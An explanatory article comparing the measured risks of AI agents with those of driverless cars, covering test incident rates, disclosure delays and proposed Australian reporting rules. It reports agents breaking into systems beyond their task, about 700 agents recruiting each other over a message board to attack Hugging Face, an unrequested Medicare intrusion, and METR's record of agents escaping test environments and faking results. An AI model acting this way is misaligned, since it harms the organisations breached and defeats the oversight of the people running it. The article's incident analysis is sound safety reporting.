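The break-ins, lawsuits and crashes don't show which kind of system is more dangerous. One problem is that Waymo's researchers could divide crashes by miles, but nobody has agreed on a similar unit of exposure for agents. Agents' results also depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 (about one in 12). The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, even though both sets of tests included Mythos 5.

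The difference is very weak evidence about the models, because AISI gave every agent an open internet connection and counted any action beyond the scope of the test, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. If test conditions and the definition of an incident can change the recorded rate for text agents this much, they would also largely determine the result of a comparison with robots.

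It isn't clear whether to count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving. As with any comparison of total risk and risk per agent, the answer depends on whether failures are independent, and here they plainly weren't. The agents recruited each other, so without the message board there might have been no attack at all. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, a figure invented for illustration, the attackers would be 2.3% of the total, but that wouldn't be a good estimate of how often an agent goes wrong on its own.

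The harms also can't be added together without deciding how much a stolen database, a teenager's death and a dented car each matter. Text agents' security incidents have so far exposed data and taken up a lot of people's time, while the chatbot cases involve deaths whose cause is in dispute. Cars have indisputably caused deaths, over many millions of miles of useful driving.

Most of the evidence about agents comes from tests, whereas the cars' record comes mostly from public roads. For those tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards that customers' models normally run with. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Ordinary use could therefore be less dangerous than the tests suggest. It could also be more dangerous, because customers connect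 agents to live systems with real permissions and rarely read the full record of what an agent did. The Medicare case is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since a research task that didn't call for hacking led to an intrusion the agency hadn't noticed.

Disclosure is uneven as well. The table shows how the affected organisations found out.

| Case | How the affected party learned of it | Approximate delay |
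|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion itself | Days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic contacted them; the two it had reached hadn't noticed | Up to three or four months |
| Open-source project in AISI's test | A maintainer spotted the malicious code | Days at most |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI emailed the agency | 84 days |
| DseWiki | Moderators found the pages | Unclear |

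The public knows about two of the five cases only because a developer searched its own records and chose to report what it found. A developer that didn't search would appear to have fewer incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, so its total may well keep rising even if its agents are now behaving better.

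Carmakers in the United States have to report incidents, but their reports aren't always honest. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

AI companies have so far decided for themselves whether to disclose incidents involving their agents, as Computertrends points out. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. It plans legislation next year that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and security incidents immediately, and would create a regulator that could carry out independent evaluations and impose penalties. Mandatory reporting would make incident counts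 more complete, but to calculate rates, the regulator would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long, and what they were connected to.
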